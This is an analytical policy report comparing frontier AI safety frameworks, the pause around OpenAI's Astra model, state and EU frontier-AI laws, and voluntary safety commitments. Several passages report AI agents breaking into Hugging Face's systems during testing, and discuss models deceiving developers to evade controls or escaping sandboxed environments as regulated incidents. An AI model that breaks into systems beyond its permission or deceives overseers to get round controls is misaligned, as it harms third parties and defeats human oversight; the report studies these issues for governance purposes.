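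Delay may have cost far more. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. Outsiders don't know the original release date, so they can't tell how much of that time was delay and how much OpenAI would have spent on testing anyway.

### Why only one company paused

| | Claude Opus 4 | Astra |
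|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Helping novices with weapons, especially biological ones | Hacking well-defended systems without human guidance |
| Finding at launch | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 | OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical |
| When the company decided to strengthen protection | After the previous model's launch, months earlier | After the July incident, and again in early August |
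| Effect on training | No announced pause | Two-week pause in some training, and a large run on hold until 28 August |
| Limits on access | Classifiers for everyone, with exemptions for vetted organisations | Strongest hacking functions only for testers and, later, vetted defenders |
| Published computing cost | "Moderate" | About 20% of monitored inference |

The difference is partly due to preparation. Anthropic chose its safeguards one model in advance and tested the classifiers on a model that did not need them. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before a model became Critical, but had not done so when Astra's results arrived. It therefore had to design protections, secure its research systems and assess the model at the same time.

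The two companies' tiers also differ. ASL-3 is closer to OpenAI's High tier than to Critical, since ASL-3 and High both concern help for people with a basic technical background. OpenAI also reached High without pausing. It treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, and Forlini reports that the slowdown that summer was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety concerns. A model that can attack a company's own systems is dangerous during training, while a model that helps novices make weapons mostly is not. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was better organised.

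### Whether the rules changed the decisions

The written rules may have caused these decisions, or the companies might have made them anyway. For Opus 4, there is reasonable evidence that the rule influenced Anthropic's decision. No public incident had forced the company to act, and the protections used computing power and staff time. Karnofsky also credits the policy with making the jailbreak protections possible. As an Anthropic employee, he has an interest in that conclusion, but he also knows how the company set its priorities.

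However, Anthropic had some control over how demanding the rule was. In the same month that it first applied ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to cover, so the launch shows only that the company met a standard it had just narrowed. It would have been a stronger test if the safeguards had not been ready by the planned launch date and Anthropic had to choose between keeping the date and waiting for the safeguards.

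The July incident makes the Astra case harder to interpret. The two-week pause followed that incident and did not result from the Critical finding. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its agents had just broken into another firm's systems, which gave it strong reasons to slow down regardless of what its framework required.

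A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that OpenAI's rule influences its decisions. If it does, the reader expects a slowdown like the one in August with a probability of 90%. If it does not, the probability is still 70%, because of the incident. After seeing the slowdown, the reader should put the probability that the rule matters at:

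0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

Without an incident, a slowdown would have been less likely if the rule didn't matter. If that probability were 30%, a slowdown would raise the reader's confidence that the rule mattered to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. The incident makes the actual slowdown much weaker evidence that the rule mattered, but it is still some evidence.

The clearest effect of the finding itself was a narrower change in how OpenAI monitored and secured Astra. OpenAI already required monitoring when it trained or evaluated its strongest models with tools. After the finding, it extended that requirement to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to the model. These changes immediately followed the finding and applied specifically to Astra, so the framework is a plausible cause.

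The rule to halt development may have had no effect of its own. On 7 August, OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the model needed extra safeguards but not a halt. When it made that finding on 1 September, it already considered the safeguards sufficient. However, OpenAI has treated other models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. If it had done the same with Astra in August, it should have halted all work on the model until it had specified a standard for Critical, but some work continued.

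OpenAI could answer that its new security requirements were that standard, and that work that met them could continue. This is a reasonable reading, but the company published the requirements in blog posts during August and never added them to the framework. It also decided alone when the requirements were good enough. A rule that named the standard in advance would have left less room for this argument.

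Anthropic's behaviour that month is an imperfect comparison. The company had already dropped its broad promise to pause and had recently disclosed incidents of its own. Axios reported that Anthropic did not think its most capable models required a pause if it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report. This is consistent with the view that a halt rule makes a pause more likely, but also with Astra having been more dangerous during development than Anthropic's models were.

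The best evidence would be internal records from before each finding. For example, if OpenAI's July schedule had Astra launching in mid-August and staff moved the date because of the Critical tier, the framework probably changed the decision. Minutes showing that a senior employee argued for an earlier launch and was overruled because of the rule would be stronger evidence. If the schedule never changed, or staff had already moved the date after the incident, the rule probably had little effect.

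Outsiders can also look for signs that a company follows its tiers by comparing the safeguards on its models. A company that follows them should strengthen its protections sharply when a model crosses a threshold, while one that relies on general caution might strengthen them gradually. Later in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High for both hacking and biological risks. It gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models rather than the full set it had built for Astra. Anthropic likewise released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 under different standards. Both cases suggest that the companies use their tiers to assign safeguards, although each might have protected its more capable model more heavily even without tiers.

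### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check the models' behaviour more easily than the companies' decisions. For Opus 4, outside experts took part in the tests, and hackers could try to get past the classifiers. But neither group could check that the classifiers were on everywhere people used the model. The gap in coverage on Anthropic's contractor platforms began in May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, and the public learned of it 15 months later.

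No US regulator had binding rules for such a model either. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published on the day of the launch, pointed out that the companies' plans were still voluntary. Anthropic (2025) later asked METR to review an assessment of Opus 4, but that assessment was about misaligned actions by the model and did not settle whether it had crossed the weapons threshold.

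Outside testers confirmed much of the increase in Astra's hacking ability. For example, Astra solved about two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The maintainers who received reports of previously unknown flaws could check that the flaws were real, but other readers could not, because OpenAI withheld the product names to protect anyone who had not yet installed a fix. OpenAI also kept its full Safeguards Report internal and published a summary, partly because the details might help attackers.

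The public had only OpenAI's account of the pause, the held run and its restart. In August, Forlini noted that the company had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face incident, which made it hard to judge whether the new protections were adequate. An assessor with access to the training logs could have confirmed when the large run stopped and restarted. To judge whether OpenAI had applied the requirements consistently, the assessor would also have needed a dated copy of them and a list of the jobs that failed.

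## What the law adds

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, no law written for frontier models required it to follow its own policy. By the time OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, California could fine a large developer that failed to follow its own framework, and the European Commission could fine one that failed to assess and reduce serious risks. New York's law applies from January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same date.

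### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their recommendations. A bill analysis published by the California Legislature described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A start-up that spends $2 billion on a frontier model but has little revenue does not have to write a framework. It must still publish basic facts about the model and report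 serious incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
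- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased weights;
- its response to incidents;
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk uses the severity threshold that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adopted, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a gang directed the model step by step would probably fall outside this definition, because people were supervising the model. The definition also omits automated AI research,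 for which both OpenAI and Anthropic have a threshold.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

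The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. This protection may matter more than the fines, since people outside the company would not be able to see most breaches of a framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

As signed in December 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the text with one modelled on California's law and removed the prohibition.

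New York and California require nearly identical frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. However, the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, so a vague framework might satisfy California but not New York.

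New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. The office can write rules, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the act lists. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. However, the New York act has no section protecting employees who report problems.

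### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois adds a compulsory outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register from January 2027. From January 2028 they must have a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

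The auditor has to say whether the developer substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the thresholds are sensible. For example, the auditor can report a missed test if the developer's framework requires biological tests every six months, but may have nothing to report if the framework requires them only every three years.

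Even so, such an audit could have caught some of the problems in earlier cases. For example, an auditor might have asked about the contractor platforms when checking whether Anthropic's biological classifiers ran everywhere its policy required.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will use and sell their models in all of them. Congress could still replace that standard, since California's act gives way where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois will accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, but only if it includes independent audits.

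### The European Union's Act and Code

The EU's AI Act covers more models because its cut-off for training compute is a tenth of the American one. Its rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most powerful models, currently apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

The Act is binding. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, though the Code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

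The Code comes closer than the state laws to requiring a risk-informed development policy. Under California's law, a framework "may" include several tiers. Under the Code, developers are to describe and justify their tiers, the safeguards each tier needs, and the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. They then have to decide whether to develop, release or use the model based on those criteria, according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

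Developers that sign the Code must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. A regularly updated forecast might have prompted OpenAI to specify the safeguards for its Critical tier before Astra's results arrived.

A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on sale, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must also send the office a report on the model before release, as ALLAI (2025) notes. It must assess its framework, including any departures from it, at least every 12 months. It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

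### The four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration 2027, framework and audits 2028 | Rules August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations |
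| Main documents | Public framework and a public report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a public audit summary and redacted report | Framework and model report for the AI Office |
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
| Changes to the framework | Publish them with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Record them in a changelog and give the AI Office access within five business days |
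| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Compliance audit | None | None | Independent, every year | By the developer itself, at least every 12 months |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
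| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The EU figures for fines come from *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. If a delay costs that company $5 million a day, a $1 million fine equals the cost of about five hours of delay. California's law does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach could lead to a larger total fine, but the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

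### The developer still sets the thresholds

All four laws require developers to have a method for managing severe risks, but none specifies how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Two companies could both comply fully with California's law even if one required such safeguards once its model enabled 1% of novice attackers to succeed and the other waited until the figure was 50%.

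The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) objects to this design. In a separate outline of federal rules, it argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This fairly describes the state laws. The EU comes closer, because the Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps risks acceptable, and the AI Office can question a weak justification. But the developer still proposes what counts as acceptable.

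A safety framework can meet legal requirements and still leave risks too high. For example, METR based a sample framework on the EU's Code and SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study with lead author Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Lawmakers tried to avoid this dilemma in SB 53 by letting companies design their own practices but requiring them to disclose evidence about the results. Officials can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later.

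The Carnegie study is broadly favourable to this approach, but California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The study concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI that fully automates AI research. Some of its contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

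### OpenAI's legal framework and its own

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for these laws and keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as going beyond the laws. Under the newer framework, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for legal compliance in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in California, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

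The division matters because SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to follow "its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI can argue that this phrase means the document it published to satisfy the law. If that reading is correct, a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary, and OpenAI could break it without breaching that part of the act.

California's attorney general could reasonably reply that the Preparedness Framework also fits the act's definition of a framework, which is documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI calls that document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A court might therefore treat the two documents as one framework, though a company that has carefully separated them has the easier argument.

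Keeping two documents may still be good for safety. If every ambitious promise exposed OpenAI to a fine, its lawyers would have a reason to remove them. With a separate voluntary policy, the company can commit to more than the law requires. The risk is that readers will assume both documents are legally enforceable.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A developer can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty by putting it in the framework it publishes under a state law. The state's attorney general can then sue if the developer breaks that promise. In the EU, signing the Code has a similar effect in practice, because the AI Office can ask a developer that relies on the Code to show that it followed its framework.

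Promises outside the legal framework can also have legal consequences. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that announces it monitors all internal use of a model, while knowing it monitors only half, could break the law even if its framework doesn't cover monitoring. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time, so a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has probably not violated this rule.

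Under the state laws, a weaker promise usually carries less legal risk for the company. Suppose one developer promises security that can stop state-backed hackers, but its security stops only criminals. A second developer promises only "appropriate" security and is less secure than the first. The second developer is more dangerous, but the attorney general would have a much clearer case against the first.

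Companies can also weaken a promise just before it applies. For example, a developer could learn on 1 March that its model has crossed a threshold and that the required safeguards aren't ready, rewrite the requirement on 2 March, and release the model on 3 March. Under the 30-day rule, it would have until 1 April to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. None of the state laws requires advance notice of the change or an official's approval.

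This manoeuvre is risky for the company. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, and if it left the old framework on its website in the meantime, the attorney general could call that misleading. It would also have to defend the change publicly within a month. A simple amendment would close most of the gap by preventing a weaker requirement from taking effect until 30 days after publication, except in an emergency.

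Several other pressures discourage weak promises. New York requires detail, and its office may be able to require more disclosure. The EU expects developers to keep up with their peers' best practice, so a company that falls far behind may have to explain why. Customers, investors and staff can also compare frameworks. But in the United States the legal incentive still favours cautious wording, and making a framework compulsory does not necessarily make it more honest or more ambitious.

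### Enforcement so far

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned what OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that were not in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods.

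The Midas Project could not test this answer in court, because only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. A company can later explain what it meant by a rule, and officials have no independent standard to check the explanation against. Clearer rules would help, but companies have little legal reason to write them.

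The public also knows little about what companies have reported to California. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing annual anonymized summaries until January 2027.

Some serious events may never appear in mandatory incident reports. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and whether the break-in meets the fourth definition is debatable. California could therefore have received no mandatory report of one of the year's most important AI incidents. This supports the Carnegie study's call for fuller reporting.

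The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

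Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not accused either company of a violation.

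The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports that view, because developers that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code probably cannot extend the Act to research that the Act exempts.

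If the lawyers are right, European law will be weakest on internal testing and use, where company policies are also weak. California's law expressly covers internal use, but it defines incidents narrowly and its fines are small. As of early December 2026, the EU has the strongest enforcement powers, while California imposes the clearest duties on internal use.

### The case for tiers set by government

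The main argument for government-set tiers is that setting a tier means deciding how much danger other people should accept. A developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, but it has no special authority to decide whether the public should bear a one in 1,000 or a one in 100,000 annual chance of an attack, and it makes money from allowing the higher risk.

A government can also set a limit for the whole industry. If five developers each accept 0.001 added successful attacks a year, as in the invented example, the total is 0.005. A regulator that wanted to keep the total at 0.001 could allow each developer 0.0002. With 20 attempts a year, the most a developer could add to each attempt's chance of success would fall from 0.00005 to 0.00001. No single developer could keep the total at 0.001 by tightening its own policy.

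Common tiers would also address Anthropic's competition argument for dropping its broad promise to pause. A legal limit would bind its American rivals too, but not developers abroad unless other governments agreed to something similar.

Several proposals now go beyond the state laws. ARI wants the federal government to hold every large developer's framework to minimum standards. Companies could still write their own policies, provided they met those standards. ARI also reports that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

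Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would also set graduated limits on autonomous AI research, with stronger safeguards as models become more capable and work with less human direction. For other dangerous capabilities, legislation would authorize officials in advance to first ask for more information or tests, then impose conditions on release and, if necessary, restrict a developer's access to computing power.

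This amounts to a set of tiers, with a public authority in charge of the consequences. Microsoft wants governments to draw on the standards companies have already developed but keep control of the requirements and the most important decisions. As a large company, Microsoft may be better able than a small one to bear the cost of such rules, but that does not make its argument wrong.

Amodei has moved in the same direction. His outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The last two would restrict development, which none of the state laws does directly.

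### The case for leaving them to developers

Developers can respond that regulators would struggle to draw good tiers. Anthropic, with full access to its own models and staff, revised its threshold for automated research twice within a few months of writing it. A legislature would have taken much longer to correct the same mistakes. SB 53 defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and state officials won't begin making annual recommendations for updating the definition until January 2027. If developers find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law won't cover those models until the legislature changes it.

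When companies have different policies, outsiders can also gather evidence by comparing them. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's response to Astra offered two such approaches, and a single early standard might have prevented one of them. A legal threshold can also encourage companies to aim just below it. If the law required strong safeguards at a score of 60 on a particular test, companies would have a reason to release models that score 59, even if the test measured the danger badly.

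Moving a decision to government does not automatically make it more predictable. According to ARI, the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models in August 2026 on unspecified criteria. A developer cannot prepare safeguards for a standard it has never seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying that standard fairly. These problems are an argument against secret rules more than against public ones.

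A federal law with minimum standards could strengthen the state system, while one that replaced it with disclosure requirements alone could remove Illinois's audits. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints.

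The two sides disagree less if they consider the decisions within a tier separately. Developers have the better claim to design tests and propose safeguards, because these depend on technical details that change every few months. Governments have the better claim to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, because these are choices made on behalf of the public that need not change with every model. A regulator could set a risk tolerance, require each company to explain how its thresholds meet it, and reject inadequate explanations.

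New York could take a small step towards this without a new law. Its office can consider additional publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, so it could plausibly ask each developer to state the level of risk its thresholds imply. The office would probably need further legislation to tell a developer that the level was too high.

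## How these policies compare with voluntary safety commitments

Until recently, nearly all of AI developers' safety promises were voluntary. Companies made the two best-known sets to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. The White House pledges list the same good practices for every signatory, however dangerous its models are. At Seoul, each company promised to write what amounts to a risk-informed development policy.

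### What companies promised the White House

Sixteen companies made the White House pledges. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight promises:

1. Red-team models, which means attacking them to find dangers, with both staff and outside experts.
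2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, their limitations and their suitable uses.
7. Study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

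In the July text, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any in the industry, so a company that lagged behind could have released its strongest model yet without having promised any tests. The September text applies these promises only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so such a release would be covered.

None of the eight promises depends on a test result. Under them, a company that finds its model can help someone make a weapon should report its safety tests as far as it responsibly can, but it can still release the model.

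The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. California's SB 53 covers the security of model weights but not research on climate change, so a company could argue that its pledges have lapsed or that they still apply.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with 16 signatories. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies reaffirmed most of the White House practices and added a method for managing severe risks. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It would continue developing or releasing a model only if the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds, and "in the extreme" it would not develop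 or release the model at all. Each company also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

Companies can define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or how people will use the model. They should explain how they chose each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so outsiders can fairly criticise a threshold that is too vague to assess.

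However, the commitments are easy to loosen. A company's approach to any of them, including the promise about not developing a model, "may evolve" as long as the company publishes an update with its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause and published its reasons at length, so it could plausibly argue that it had kept its Seoul commitments.

### The four instruments side by side

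| | White House pledges | Seoul commitments | Company safety frameworks | Legally required frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | For testing, a major release of a model stronger than the company's best | A risk that reaches the company's own threshold | Usually a capability threshold | Training compute and, in the US, revenue; then the framework's own thresholds |
| How exact it is | Broad aims, with no minimum amount of testing | Lists what a framework should contain, but no danger levels | Ranges from detailed tiers to general aims | Lists topics and deadlines, but no danger levels |
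| Who sets the tiers | Nobody, because there are none | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" | The company | The company, though EU officials can question them |
| Who verifies | No assigned body | No assigned body, but companies explain any outside role | Mostly the company, with some outside reviewers | Officials, and independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Who may change it | No procedure | Each company can change its approach if it explains why | The company's leaders or board | The company, which must disclose the change |
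| What a breach costs | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation, unless the company misled people or the law covers the promise | Fines, and in the EU possible limits on selling the model |

The main advance at Seoul was to make companies' duties depend on risk, and the laws mainly added to this by letting officials penalise companies that ignore their duties.

### One promise in four versions

All four instruments deal with testing before release, but in different ways.

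- **White House pledges.** The company red-teams every major public release that the pledges cover. It pays attention to a list of dangers that includes biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. No result prevents a release.
- **Seoul commitments.** The company assesses risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It goes ahead only if the remaining risk is below its thresholds.
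- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.** OpenAI tests any deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold it has not yet dealt with. If the model reaches High for biological weapons or hacking, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before release.
- **California's SB 53.** A large developer describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities, follows that description, and publishes a summary of the results when it releases a new frontier model.

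The differences show up when a company trains from scratch a small model that is weaker overall than its flagship but much better at virology. The White House pledge on testing does not cover this model. The Seoul commitments probably don't either, because they define frontier AI as matching or exceeding the most advanced models. SB 53 requires no report on it if its training compute stayed below the law's cut-off. OpenAI's framework would require tests if the model had a plausible chance of reaching a new biological threshold.

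In this case, OpenAI's own policy is the strictest of the four because its trigger is most directly tied to the danger. But if the company skipped the test, outsiders might never find out, and officials could act only if a law also covered the promise.

### How well companies kept the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 signatories. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the promises' wording, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

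The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four indicators (13%). The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
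| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for labelling is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Security has two averages only because the study lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the table of results. Security has the lowest average either way.

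Seven of the 16 companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming, and eight had published evidence of external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the listed risks. By contrast, all 16 had reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of a partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

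The study also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. It did not compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group of signatories scored higher because the pledges better matched its existing practices. The study is better evidence that the pledges were poorly designed for checking, since two years after the first companies signed, outsiders still could not tell whether most signatories had kept several basic promises. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, promises suited to each company's role, and regular public progress reports.

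### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, for a total of 20. By December 2025, METR had counted 12 that had published a safety framework, including ten of the original 16.

An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published a policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two other signatories are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

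Many companies missed the original deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project (2025) reported in February that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

A company can publish a framework without fulfilling the promise it made in Seoul. Of the 12 published frameworks, METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi) and Microsoft. The Seoul text allows thresholds based on something other than capability, so a framework without capability thresholds may still keep the promise. But Cohere's framework lacked all three, and it is hard to see how it could commit the company to stopping.

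### A rubric for judging frameworks

Counting a framework's elements does not show whether it would work. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging a framework, with 21 indicators that make the criteria more specific.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
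| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? |
| Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have enough power to do so? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

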